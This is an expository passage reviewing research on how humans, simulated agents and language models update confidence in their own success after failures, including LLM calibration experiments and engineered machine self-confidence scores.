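Zamfir and Dayan also simulated agents whose explanations and beliefs affect each other. An agent's belief about its skill, *s*, changes after each result by

$$\Delta s=\alpha\,\big(o-\sigma(s)\big)$$

where *o* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the belief into an expected chance of winning. The learning rate α is higher for results the agent attributes to itself. The lower its opinion of its skill, the more likely it is to blame itself for a loss.

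With some settings, chance differences in how agents explained their first few wins grew over time, even though all the agents had the same results. Other settings produced agents that seemed healthy until they hit a losing streak. One of these "vulnerable" agents learned more from losses it blamed on itself than an ordinary agent did (a learning rate of 0.15 rather than 0.10), and its tendency to blame itself rose more steeply as its opinion of its skill fell. By these formulas, 25 losses in a row would lower an ordinary agent's expected chance of winning from 50% to about 30% on average, and a vulnerable agent's to about 23%.

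Neither figure is especially pessimistic for an agent that knows only that it has lost 25 times, since a Beta(1,1) count would give it a 4% chance of winning. The vulnerable agent differs in becoming more pessimistic than an ordinary agent with the same record. Zamfir and Dayan add that such an agent might also avoid attempts that could restore its confidence. An agent that gives up after bad luck falls into the same learning trap.

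### Why the experiments disagree

These experiments measured different stages of learning from a failure. Okamoto and colleagues asked whether people thought a result reflected their skill. Müller-Pinzler and colleagues measured how much people changed their opinion of themselves after results that seemed to be about their performance. Someone can dismiss most failures as bad luck and still take the rest very seriously. Rouault and colleagues studied what happens when people get no results and must rely on how confident they felt.

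The term "learning rate" also means different things across the three studies. Okamoto and colleagues found that successes carried more weight when players decided between skill and chance. Their model gives each player a fixed opinion of her own ability, so it can't show whether a failure lowers that opinion. The learning rates in the other two studies describe changes in that opinion directly.

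In the studies of intelligence and disease, people learned more from good news about themselves than from bad news. How people respond could depend on whether they can improve, whether they can blame something else, and how much they care about the result. None of these experiments varied those conditions separately, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Language models that predict their own success

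In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut ran three experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, and models released since then may behave differently.

The first experiment used 1,140 short programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task and attempted the task in a separate conversation. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident on average. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

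Barkan and colleagues also measured how well each model's estimates separated the tasks it would solve from those it wouldn't. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Most models scored above 0.5.

A model can be good at distinguishing tasks it can solve from tasks it can't and still be badly overconfident. If it gives a 95% chance of success to every task it can solve and 90% to every task it can't, its AUROC is 1, but its average estimate will be at least 90% even if it solves few of them. After failures, a model could therefore correct its average estimate without getting better at choosing tasks, or the reverse.

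### Nine contracts

The second experiment offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. If the model accepted a contract, it earned $1 for a correct solution and lost $1 for an incorrect one. It could see all its earlier contracts and results when deciding on the next. Each model could solve half the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted its own success perfectly would accept only the tasks it could solve and earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. The researchers ran 512 sequences, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

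The models responded very differently to their failures:

- Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective. By the fifth contract it accepted only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. Its average estimate of its chance of success fell much less and stayed well above 50%.
- GPT 4.1 hardly changed its estimates or the share of contracts it accepted. Its profits stayed near zero.
- The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also increased their profits substantially. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models, although it was a more capable model than some of them.

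On the ninth contract, every model still estimated its chance of success at more than 50% on average. The instructions told the models to treat a failed contract as a sign of overconfidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would have adjusted without that guidance.

Some remaining overconfidence could be reasonable after so few results. An agent that starts with a Beta(8,2) prior, which gives an estimate of 80%, and then succeeds in four of eight attempts should lower its estimate only to 12/18, or 67%. But an agent whose estimate barely moves after repeated failures would need a prior close to certainty, which is hard to justify for unfamiliar tasks.

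### Better decisions without better discrimination

The successful models' profits rose mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. They became only slightly better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. For example, suppose a cautious model accepts a contract only if it estimates at least an 80% chance of success. At first it estimates a 95% chance for 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and an 85% chance for the rest, so it accepts every contract. The table shows what happens if it then lowers every estimate by 10 percentage points, or becomes perfectly calibrated.

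| Estimates | Average estimate | Contracts accepted | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 95% or 85% | 90% | 100% | $0 |
| Lowered, 85% or 75% | 80% | 50% | $0.20 |
| Calibrated, 70% or 30% | 50% | 0% | $0 |

Lowering the estimates makes the model profitable, though it is no better at telling which tasks it can do and still overestimates its success rate by 30 percentage points. Perfect calibration makes it unprofitable again, because it still requires an 80% chance of success when any chance above 50% would be profitable. More accurate stated confidence therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions. Nor does the profit from lowering the estimates show that the model has learned which tasks it can do.

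Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. Part of their evidence is strong: each model quite consistently accepted contracts above some cut-off and declined those below it, which suggests that the stated estimates had something to do with its choices. They also worked out how much each model seemed to value money from those cut-offs, and found that every model preferred more money to less. But this second test can't fail. If *p* is the cut-off at wealth *w*, their formula implies

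$$u(w+1)-u(w)=\frac{1-p}{p}\,\big(u(w)-u(w-1)\big)$$

where *u* is the value of having that much money. As long as *p* is between 0 and 1, every extra dollar comes out as valuable if one of them is. The cut-offs do show caution, because they were above 50%, and this caution partly made up for the models' overconfidence.

A model that declined a contract got no evidence about whether it would have succeeded, so a model that became too selective would get few results showing that it should accept more.

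### Confidence during a longer task

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 real software problems. Each model could run up to 70 commands per problem, and after every command it estimated its chance of success. It gave a final estimate after submitting its solution but didn't learn whether the solution worked.

The estimates mostly did not improve as the models learned more about a problem, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT 4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. By the end, four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure than they had been after the first command: GPT 4o, GPT 4.1, o1, and GPT 5.1 with reasoning switched off. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

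The Sonnet models' estimates rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first made success easier to predict. But their estimates also rose gradually on problems they went on to fail, which later undid the gain. The same models had adjusted well to failed contracts, perhaps because a failed contract came with a clear result, while a failing attempt at a software problem can look like progress until someone tests it.

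Later work also found that finishing a task doesn't necessarily make a model a better judge of it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026) reports that models were less well calibrated when they judged a finished solution than when they forecast success before starting. It also reports that a model's preference for its own work doesn't explain the overconfidence.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026) distinguishes between predicting which tasks will go badly and predicting which attempts will. The study tested Qwen2.5, an older model, on simulated household tasks. The smaller, 7-billion-parameter version succeeded only 20% of the time before any special training. Across different tasks, its confidence during an attempt predicted success fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.88 in one set of results and 0.74 in another. But when comparing successful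 and failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was only 0.65 in both sets. Counting the steps an attempt had taken predicted success better, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.68.

The model's confidence seems to have depended more on the difficulty of the task than on how well the attempt was going. In a test with the randomness in its answers turned off, it gave itself exactly a 50% chance of success before every task.

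### Building self-assessment into a machine

An engineer can also calculate an agent's confidence from its plans and models instead of asking the agent for a number. Israelsen and colleagues call their approach factorized machine self-confidence because it separates confidence into the five scores described earlier: expected outcomes, planner quality, model quality, understanding of the user, and past experience. A delivery truck with an excellent planner and a poor map would score high on planner quality and low on model quality, so its user could see that the map needs fixing.

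The approach borrows from safety margins in engineering. A bridge that can carry twice its expected load deserves more confidence than one that can barely carry it, but a very uncertain load lowers that confidence. To compute the outcome score, the agent simulates its plan many times and checks how comfortably the results meet a standard set by the user. If 90% of a truck's simulated deliveries arrive within an hour but only 40% within half an hour, the plan should get a high score from a user who needs delivery within an hour and a low score from one who needs it within half an hour.

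The planner score compares the agent's planner with a more trusted one. Running the trusted planner on every new task could take too long, so a second model predicts how well the trusted planner would do.

Israelsen and colleagues have built and tested only these two of their five scores. In simulated deliveries, both behaved as intended when the task and the planner changed. The other three are still proposals, including the score for past experience, the only one designed specifically to use the agent's track record. Failed deliveries therefore lower the outcome score only if they change the simulations, which is the same weakness as in the truck that had never considered rain.

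The simulations tested whether the scores responded sensibly to different tasks and planners. They didn't test whether seeing the scores would help people make better decisions about when to send the truck. Israelsen and colleagues leave that question to separate studies with human users.
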